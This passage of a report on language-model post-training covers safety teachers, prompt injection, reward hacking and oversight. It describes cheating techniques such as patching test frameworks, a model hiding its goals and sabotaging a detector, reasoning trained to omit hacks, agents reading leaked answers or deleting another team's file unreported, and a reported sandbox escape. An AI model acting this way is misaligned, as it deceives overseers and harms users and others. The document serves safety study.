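| Omniscience, accuracy | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
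| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 37.8 | – | 46.1 | 70.2 |

The base model here had already been trained on instructions and agent tasks late in pretraining. The merged model beat the specialists on several tests and improved on Terminal-Bench, which had no specialist, but it lost about a third of the gain on τ³-Banking. SFT then improved τ³-Banking, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and the avoidance of made-up answers more than reinforcement learning and merging had.

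These results show that merging can work on a very large model, but the team didn't compare it with distillation at that size. For the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, the team merged two specialists and then used on-policy distillation instead of SFT. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also combines merging with distillation. It describes the gains from merging large language models as less reliable, and merges parameters only to give distillation a better starting point.

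K2-Horizon also reverses InstructGPT's order, because reinforcement learning comes first and the largest model finishes by imitating text from other models.

### One safety teacher among many

InstructGPT used one reward model to score responses on every subject. When a laboratory trains specialist models, safety can become a separate domain. Xiaomi lists "safety alignment" as a specialist domain alongside mathematics and general reasoning, and used a model applying rubrics to provide the reward for safety training.

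NVIDIA included safety in its mixed reinforcement learning and then trained a teacher specifically for indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in their CV to delete the other applications.

NVIDIA's training tasks start with a harmless request from the user. To carry it out, the agent has to read text such as a patient's notes or a support ticket, which contains a hidden instruction to use a different, more sensitive tool. Following the instruction would mean taking an unauthorised action, changing data, disrupting a service or stealing data. To make the instructions persuasive, NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each one until the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and kept only the successful versions.

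A program then checks whether the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted. This gives part of safety training a verifiable reward, so the policy can't earn reward by persuading a judge. But the program only looks for the target tool with the target arguments, so an agent that obeyed the attacker's instruction in a slightly different way would apparently pass. The attacks also only had to work on Nano, a much weaker model than Ultra.

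Preference training has also moved to the specialist models. NVIDIA still trains its chat teacher with several rounds of RLHF, using a generative reward model as the judge. The teacher for instructions and factual accuracy also trains on some RLHF data to keep its answers helpful. The final student learns these preferences indirectly, from the teachers' probabilities.

NVIDIA's design sends each domain's prompts to that domain's teacher, which could leave gaps. If a software task contains a malicious instruction in a code comment, the rollout is scored by the software teacher, which learned mainly from whether code passed hidden tests. The safety teacher affects such a case only if the student applies to code what it learned from that teacher on CVs and support tickets. That may well happen, since distillation often improved skills across domains, but it needs testing.

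### K2-Horizon's safety results

None of K2-Horizon's five specialists covers safety. The team tested all six finished models, first as chatbots and then as agents.

The chat tests had 88 tasks and 16,458 prompts per model, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests. Compared with the institute's previous model, K2-V2, it was worse at resisting jailbreaks (0.918 against 0.967) but better at answering harmless requests (0.800 against 0.637). Both models averaged 0.901 overall. K2-Horizon still refused about half the prompts in the hardest set of harmless requests.

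The agent tests were more worrying. The team gave four models the same tools in a sealed environment, with 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones. A judge model read the full record of most tasks and decided whether the agent had given the attacker usable help.

| Result | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct malicious request: full refusal | 58.2% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
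| Direct malicious request: no usable help | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Prompt injection: full refusal | 2.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Prompt injection: no usable help | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmless task: completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

There were only 40 injection tasks, so a single task changes a model's score by 2.5 points, and K2-Horizon's result is effectively the same as Kimi K3's and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Even the best model, GLM-5.2, gave usable help on 45% of the tasks. The comparison didn't include Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it can't show whether a dedicated safety teacher helps.

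K2-Horizon did best when a request stated its harmful purpose and much worse when the harm lay in the action. On malicious tasks involving files, it refused 30% of direct requests, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2. The *K2-Horizon* team calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to the wording of an attack but often misses what its own actions would do. The team advises against letting any of the six models work unattended with broad permissions.

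Merging probably isn't the main cause. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model went through only SFT, with no reinforcement learning or merging, and it withheld usable help in 59.1% of all malicious tasks, against 58.3% for the largest model. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model was less capable. It completed only 66.7% of the harmless tasks, so it may have withheld help in some malicious tasks because it couldn't do them.

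### Safety before and after merging

The published before-and-after comparisons measure skills. Xiaomi's comparison uses twelve tests and NVIDIA's uses eleven, but none of them cover refusals, jailbreaks or prompt injection. Ma and colleagues tested mathematics, instruction following and software tasks. The K2-Horizon team ran its safety tests only on finished models, so the results can't separate the effects of the specialists' training, the merge and the 330 billion tokens of SFT.

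The closest substitute for a test of refusals is a test of whether the model makes things up. On that measure, Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 80% of its teacher's advantage, and K2-Horizon's merged model did better than its specialist. Both results are encouraging, because admitting ignorance, like refusing, requires a model to hold back an answer. But each lab had trained a specialist for this behavior. MiMo got worse at creative writing, where no specialist did better than the student.

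NVIDIA could fill part of this gap by using its existing program to run the injection tasks on the student before distillation, on the safety teacher, and on the student after each round. Outsiders could do much of this work for K2-Horizon, because the institute has published checkpoints from every stage of training.

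## Reward hacking in reasoning training: reports from Anthropic, Google and K2-Horizon

Most of the specialist models that laboratories trained in 2026 got their rewards from programs that checked their work. A checker tests only what its writers thought to test, so a policy that passes without doing the task earns the same reward as one that does it. With a learned reward model, a policy usually drifts only gradually towards whatever the model overrates, but with a checker, a single trick can earn full reward for a failed attempt.

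Anthropic's researchers found that learning to get false scores on coding tasks can also change how a model behaves in other settings.

### A model that learned to cheat on coding tests

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many other ways. The team wanted to know whether reward hacks learned in real training environments could have this effect.

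Researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it further on synthetic documents that described these hacks or by describing them in the system prompt. One hack ends the program early with the signal for success, another returns an object that counts as equal to any answer, and another alters the testing software so that it reports every test as passed. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where they knew such hacks would work.

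The model learned to hack its rewards, as the researchers expected. When the hacking rose sharply during training, the model also did worse on their tests for wider misbehaviour, although no training task had rewarded such behaviour.

When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a harmless answer. In one response, the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to be helpful to people. The model also cooperated with supposed malicious actors. In another test, it worked as a coding agent on the code for this same research project, where the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking. In 12% of runs, it tried to sabotage the work in ways that would have made the tool less effective.

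MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, where a model learns from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things. Rewarding the model for cheating may therefore also strengthen the general character that goes with it. The results of one of their remedies support this explanation.

### Why RLHF repaired the chat behaviour

The team then gave the misaligned model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, including by sabotaging the research code.

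This is probably because training applied the reward only to responses to chat prompts. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in chat get the same score on those prompts, so training does not favor the first. The second is also harder to catch, because a developer who tests it with more chat prompts will find nothing wrong.

This matters for pipelines like DeepSeek-R1's, which follow a long stage of training on checkable rewards with a short stage of preference training. If the long stage has taught the model to hack rewards, a few hundred steps on everyday requests may improve only its everyday answers.

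### Three remedies

The first remedy was to stop the model from learning the hacks, either by closing the loopholes or by penalising rollouts that used them. A model that never earned reward by hacking did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This works only to the extent that developers can find the hacks, and finding them gets harder as tasks get longer and the hacks more inventive.

More varied safety training also worked. When the RLHF prompts included situations closer to agentic work, the improvement extended to agentic tasks.

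The third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to present hacking as acceptable. In one version, the researchers asked the model to hack whenever it could because this would help them understand their environments. The model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A milder approach, telling the model only that its task was to make the grading script pass, also worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues compare this to a party game in which players have to lie and nobody thinks them dishonest for it. A model that has permission to hack apparently doesn't learn to see itself as dishonest.

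Anthropic has said it uses inoculation prompting in training Claude. The method is useful when developers suspect that some loopholes remain, because it makes undetected hacks less harmful. But it does not stop the hacking itself, so a model trained this way may still have learned to pass tests without solving tasks.

### What was artificial

The experiment used Anthropic's own coding tasks and reinforcement learning method, but the researchers arranged the rest to make hacking likely. They used documents or a prompt to tell the model about the hacks, which it might not have found by itself. They also selected tasks with known loopholes, while a production run would mix these with many tasks that have none. A programmer who read the code would have recognised the hacks at once. No Claude model that customers use came out of this experiment, and the team thought the misaligned models were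 not yet dangerous, because ordinary safety tests would expose them.

The experiment shows that hacking in real environments can cause broader misalignment, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. The documents may be the least artificial part of the experiment, because descriptions of these hacks are now on the public web and can enter later models' pretraining data. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions a later Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

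### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Models often state plainly in their reasoning that they are about to take a shortcut, so a developer might try to prevent hacking by penalising such statements. Google penalised them by accident in one training run and published the result in October 2026 with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage. The run was a small one that Google already had on file, and no production model came out of it. Google compared the beginning of the run with the end:

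| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. As a rough illustration, if the 26% rise were a rise in the number of hacks, from 100 to 126, the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that relies on the reasoning would report 10% fewer hacks while missing about four times as many as before.

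Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, and mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although it rests on one pair of small runs.

Under GRPO, penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut can train a policy to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a task it can't yet solve honestly. Two fail and get a reward of 0. The other two use the same shortcut to pass the tests and get 1, but only one mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. Both shortcut attempts have an advantage of +1. If a grader reads the reasoning and takes away the reward of the attempt that mentions the shortcut, that attempt's advantage falls to −0.58, the same as the two failures, and the other's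 rises to +1.73. If the grader had examined the code instead, both shortcut attempts would have got 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from either.

### Other pipelines that train on reasoning

The same problem can arise whenever the text of the reasoning affects the reward, even if developers did not intend to penalize honesty. DeepSeek took this risk with R1, whose safety reward model scored the reasoning along with the answer. OpenAI did not show o1's reasoning to the judge during reinforcement learning.

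The harm from rewarding a model's reasoning probably depends on what the reward measures. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and NVIDIA rewarded shorter reasoning. Neither reward depends on whether the model admits to a shortcut, so neither directly discourages the admission. A strong reward for brevity could still remove it, because explaining a shortcut uses tokens and does not help the rollout pass.

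SFT can also teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, even without any reward. Labs often discard training examples whose reasoning looks bad, as OpenAI's judge did for o1. If two examples use the same shortcut and the filter removes only the one that mentions it, the student will learn from the one that doesn't. A lab that trains on another company's reasoning also inherits the effects of any pressure that company applied to it, and usually cannot find out what that pressure was.

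A model's reasoning can be an incomplete account of what it is doing even when training leaves that reasoning alone. In Google's run, 11.2% of hacks already went unmentioned in the reasoning at the start. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought.

### K2-Horizon's audit

The K2-Horizon team looked for reward hacking in the finished model. *K2-Horizon* reports that the largest model scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The model attempted each task eight times and passed the tests in 500 of the 712 runs. The team then gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the full record of each passing run, along with the task, the reference solution and the test output, and asked it to decide whether the agent had solved the task by its own reasoning.

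It flagged 24 of the 500 passes, or 4.8%. Counting these as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

| What the agent did | Passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in setup files that should not have revealed it | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the public project on which the task was based | 5 |
| Used a correct result hidden in the supplied files, such as a project's history | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
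| Made the tests pass without solving the task | 2 |

Only the last two passes involved tampering with the check. In the other 22, the agent found information it was not supposed to have. Nine of those 22 depended on material from public repositories, so cutting off the internet would have prevented more than a third of all flagged passes. NVIDIA had banned certain git commands in its software repair data for much the same reason.

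In one run, the agent had to recover lost records from a database and accidentally deleted the file it needed. It noticed a GitHub access token on the machine and reasoned that the task might come from a public benchmark. It found the task online, wrote "Jackpot!", downloaded an encrypted copy of the missing file, and decrypted it to recover all the records. The word "Jackpot" appears in four of the 500 passes, and the judge flagged all four. Each time, the agent carried out the required procedure itself, but could do so only because of the leaked information.

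An agent that says it has read the answer is easy to catch. If the agent doesn't mention it, a judge would find it harder to tell whether it read the answer or worked it out, and Google's training run shows how a model can learn to leave such things out. The audit also covered only passing runs, so it missed any failed attempts to cheat. The judge may have flagged some honest runs as cheating too, and the team does not report checking its verdicts by hand.

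All 24 hacks behind the 4.8% average were on 10 tasks. The model made 80 attempts at those tasks, so it passed by hacking in 30% of them. On one task, repairing part of a programming language, it copied the public fix in five of eight attempts. Most of the other 79 tasks may have offered no easy shortcut. If so, the overall rate largely measures how well the benchmark's designers had closed the loopholes.

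K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning did not use tasks related to Terminal-Bench, so the model did not learn these particular shortcuts by earning reward for them on such tasks. It may have learned to take shortcuts in general from other tasks or from the agent records it imitated in SFT, but the audit can't show which.

### Rates across models

A developer's audit of its own model is hard to compare with anyone else's. The security company Gray Swan runs the same private tests on models from many developers and began publishing the results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports reward hacking rates for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA gives the rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

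| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai (which makes GLM) and Moonshot were among the worst.

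Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than the K2-Horizon team does. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) writes that the definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan also measures cheating as a share of all runs, while the K2-Horizon team measured it as a share of passes, so K2-Horizon's 4.8% does not show that it cheats as rarely as Claude.

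### How much a low rate shows

The spread between models is the best evidence that developers can reduce reward hacking. All these companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, yet some of their agents cheat in about 1% of runs and others in more than half. Even within Google, the rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If training on checkable rewards made cheating unavoidable, the rates would probably be closer together. The tests are also private, so it is hard for developers to train a model to pass them.

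A model's measured cheating rate depends heavily on which scenarios are tested. If a model always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, its average rate is 4%. Claude's 4.1% could therefore mean a small chance of cheating almost anywhere, or near-certain cheating in one kind of situation. The two cases call for different precautions, and readers can't tell from the average which one applies.

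Estimates of how often models cheat can differ widely, as cybersecurity tests show. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) notes that two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis then tested 22 models on 23 tasks and reviewed each run individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The earlier audits used other models and methods, so their lower estimates were not necessarily wrong, but they would have been a poor basis for trusting these models on these tasks.

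Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and listed what they must not do, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a similar drop for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, on coding problems with no honest solution. The model hacked 37.5% of them under ordinary instructions and 20.0% when told not to. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but raised the rate of the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 24.0% to 31.6%.

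*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the worry that such cheating indicates worse behaviour when more is at stake. Anthropic's experiment gives that worry some support, but the model trained with inoculation prompting hacked nearly every task and otherwise behaved fairly well. Conversely, a developer could suppress hacking in familiar tests after training had already caused wider misalignment, much as chat-based RLHF improved behaviour in chat but did not remove the sabotage. A low hacking rate in a released model is therefore weak evidence about what it learned during training.

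Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Even rare failures can be serious. In the same month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI may well have improved its training since then, as its GPT-6.2 models came out months later and have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table. But at a rate of 0.8%, agents would still cheat in about 8,000 of a million runs like those in Gray Swan's tests, and the rate doesn't measure how much damage the worst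 of those runs would do.

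## Which safety assumptions of the original recipe still hold

An InstructGPT policy could not have broken into Hugging Face, because it had no tools and each episode ended after one answer of at most 1,000 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues designed their safeguards for such a model. Some of their assumptions no longer hold because agents now work on much longer tasks and get much more training. Others were doubtful from the start, so going back to the 2022 recipe would not make them true.

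### Human judgement behind the reward

InstructGPT's rewards came from a model fitted to human rankings, so people were one step removed from every reward. They are often much further removed now. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which covers DeepSeek-V4's predecessor, describes about 85,000 tasks for training agents, 64% of which had prompts written by models.

The largest group is about 50,000 search questions. One agent explored an obscure topic and wrote a question with its answer. Several others tried to answer it, and another agent checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the reference answer passed this check and every other answer failed. This selects hard questions, but it can also concentrate mistakes. Suppose the checker misses 20 wrong reference answers out of 1,000. The other agents will nearly always disagree with a wrong reference, so all 20 questions stay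 in. If the agents all fail on one in ten of the remaining 980, another 98 stay in, and the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 17%.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an agent that wrote 4,417 general tasks, such as planning a trip under a list of budget rules, along with a solution to each task and a program to check it. If a solution failed the check, the agent could change the solution or the program until the solution passed. The paper mentions no human reviewer in this process.

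People had more influence on the 24,667 software tasks. DeepSeek took bug reports, fixes and tests from GitHub, so programmers who were only maintaining their own projects wrote the tests that now determine the reward. Human preferences also remain in the data that teaches judge models what a good answer looks like.

People can read a checking program, which they couldn't do with InstructGPT's reward model, and this is the best reason not to worry too much. Fixing a faulty checker also corrects the reward for every rollout it scores afterwards. But someone has to inspect the checkers, and DeepSeek's general tasks alone involve 1,827 separate environments. Human judgement still influences the reward in most pipelines, though more weakly and less directly than in 2022.

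### Reading the whole output

Contractors could read an InstructGPT response in a few minutes. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production training run, with these medians:

| Type of task | Duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
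| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

These times are how long the machine runs, and they presumably include some waiting for tools. Lambert thinks the longer rollouts probably contain millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. That single day also had about four times as many rollouts as InstructGPT's whole reinforcement learning stage.

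Much of the work of reading what models write is now automated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It had previously concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest.

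OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

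OpenAI estimates that monitoring rollouts takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a great deal between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so the total overhead is unknown.

Detectors improve on InstructGPT's oversight in one respect, because they can run on every token of every rollout, whereas no contractor looked at InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts in 2022. People can also still check many results without reading the whole record, since 249 turns of software work may end in a 20-line change. But reviewing the change won't reveal that an agent deleted another team's file along the way. Investigators that read the model's reasoning also depend on it to disclose what the model does, and Google's accidental penalty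 made such disclosure less likely. Detectors that read the model's internal activity may help, because they don't rely on what the model writes.

A person can still check all of a short chat answer, but this safeguard is gone for long agent tasks, where people mostly see what a program has selected for them.

### Closeness to a known reference

InstructGPT's KL penalty kept the policy close to an SFT model trained on human demonstrations. DeepSeek used a very weak penalty for R1 and repeatedly replaced the reference model, while Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon dropped the penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps it but varies its strength by domain, because a weak penalty or none sometimes improved results in mathematics.

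Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning keeps a policy near its starting point even without a KL penalty. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without the penalty, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models improved at the new task while their benchmark scores barely changed. The SFT models reached similar skill at the new task only by losing much more of their old ability.

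The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted well how much a model forgot. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to where the training text comes from. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces with some probability, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. SFT pulls the model towards the solution in the examples, even if it is far away.

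The toy experiment supports this explanation. SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's predictions. SFT on output from a model trained with reinforcement learning also caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. This suggests that rejection sampling, which trains a model on its own best responses, should also cause fairly little forgetting.

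It is much less clear that the result applies to a modern pipeline. Each experiment taught a small model one new task, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained for thousands of steps on many kinds of task. DeepSeek had found that a policy can move far from its starting point over a run that long. These shifts can also add up across stages, because each stage stays close to the model it started from, not to the first model in the chain. Most pipelines also include SFT on text from other sources. K2-Horizon's largest model finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens of such text, mostly written by other companies' models, and Shenfeld and colleagues themselves say this kind of training can move a model arbitrarily far.

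Even where the policy does stay close, closeness is weak protection against a behaviour that the starting model already shows occasionally. Suppose the original policy $\pi_0$ does something with probability $p$. The nearest policy that always does it keeps only those rollouts and scales up their probabilities by $1/p$, so its distance from the original is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

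If the model uses a certain hack once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the model. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the KL penalty would be 0.14, much smaller than a reward of 1 for passing the tests.

This is also the best argument that losing the penalty matters less than it seems. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, and the calculation suggests it would rarely have stopped a high-reward hack. A much stronger penalty might stop such hacks, but it would also block useful skills that are equally rare in the starting model. The real loss is a fixed point of comparison. NVIDIA and Xiaomi partly restored one by using frozen copies of the student as teachers, but only for some prompts.

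### The size of post-training

InstructGPT's post-training used about 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. DeepSeek's proportion was lower at first. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training and about 2.66 million for pretraining, or 0.2%, though the post-training figure probably leaves out the training of the R1-series models from which V3 learned to reason. R1 and its experiments took 147,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 5.5% of V3's pretraining. By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining, and the team expected that additional compute would further improve its reasoning.

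OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have gone much further. In a SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert reproduces, post-training's share of the two companies' combined compute rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, but if they are right, post-training now takes about eight times as much compute as pretraining. As recently as June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining.

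These shares describe whole companies, and a single model's training could look different. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, so much of the 55% may have gone to experiments and abandoned runs. The shift also isn't universal, since pretraining still took most of K2-Horizon's compute. Post-training its largest model took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning.

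Pretraining also still matters a great deal. It is usually measured by pretraining loss, which is lower when a base model predicts unseen text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code, has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then.

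The assumption that post-training is small was true in 2022 but is now false at the leading companies. The main reason to be less worried about this growth is that a large compute budget need not change the model much. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating rollouts, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information. The 5.3 million accuracy rewards in R1-Zero's run therefore carried less than 0.7 megabytes. But one bit can reinforce every token in a rollout thousands of tokens long, so even this little feedback changed R1-Zero's behaviour a great deal.

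### New abilities or existing ones

OpenAI also assumed in 2022 that post-training mostly brought out abilities the base model already had. Researchers still disagree about whether this is true of RLVR. One way to test it is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose RLVR raises a model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from 2% to 60%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model would already solve about 87% of these problems at least once. One interpretation is that RLVR made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones.

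The training method gives this view some support. GRPO can help only if the policy already succeeds sometimes on its own. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept a general agent task only if the model had solved it at least once in 100 attempts.

Those who think RLVR adds abilities can point to how much models have improved without a new base model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, because it does not depend on that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3, according to oaoage's *Anthropic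 の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

These figures show that post-training greatly affects what a user gets. They don't settle the dispute, because the index measures what a model normally achieves, not what GPT-4o might have managed in thousands of attempts. The timing of the improvement doesn't settle it either. Epoch AI found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning but some months before o1 came out.

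On long tasks, the view that training concentrates existing ability and the view that it adds new ability may largely describe the same thing. If a task takes 249 turns, like Microsoft AI's median software rollout, and fails if any turn goes wrong, a model that gets each turn right 95% of the time completes about three attempts in a million. At 99% per turn, it completes about one in 12. Making each turn somewhat more reliable looks like concentration, but it lets the model do a job that it practically never completed before.

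That difference is large for safety purposes, whatever one calls it. A developer who gave the weaker model 100 attempts would almost certainly see it fail every time and might conclude that it lacked the ability. Testing the base model can therefore show which kinds of behaviour training might strengthen, but it is a poor guide to how often the finished model will behave in those ways or how much it will be able to do.

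SFT on a stronger model's output more clearly adds something. For example, training a Qwen model to imitate R1 improved its mathematics far more than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. Pretraining has also changed. K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, with examples of reasoning, planning and following instructions, and its developers added records of agents at work before post-training began. A base model like this has already learned much of what InstructGPT's contractors had to demonstrate.

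Anyone with enough computing power could test the dispute on K2-Horizon by running its published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning many times on the same problems. The reassuring argument is that a very large number of attempts by the base model might reveal most of what reinforcement learning could bring out. Making that many attempts is practical for school mathematics, but much less so for tasks that take an hour and a half each.

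### Who set the preferences

In 2022, outsiders could read a general description of InstructGPT's contractors and excerpts from their instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish much fuller instructions, so the assumption that outsiders can read written instructions still holds at these two companies, although OpenAI also has internal policies that the public can't read.

It has become much harder to know whose judgement was used to apply the written principles. A judge model grades each response by a standard it learned in training, and that training may include other models' judgements and the preferences of unnamed people. DeepSeek-V3.2's judge uses a separate rubric for each prompt, so even a reader with access to all the rubrics would have far more to read than one constitution. A model that learns from other companies' models can also pick up habits that the written principles don't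 cover.

Some developers try to control what shapes their models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a reasoning model trained without distillation from third-party models, and argues that developers who can't account for what shaped a model "cannot fully understand its behavior". This policy removes one unknown, but a company that follows it may still not tell the public whose preferences it used.

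The loss of identifiable contractors may matter less because their ages and nationalities never explained why the model answered a given question as it did. Public rules are more useful than those details to someone contesting a decision. But rules leave room for interpretation, and in 2022 OpenAI could at least ask a contractor how they had read an instruction. A judge model can also generate an explanation, but it may not be the real reason for the verdict.

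### Preference training at the end

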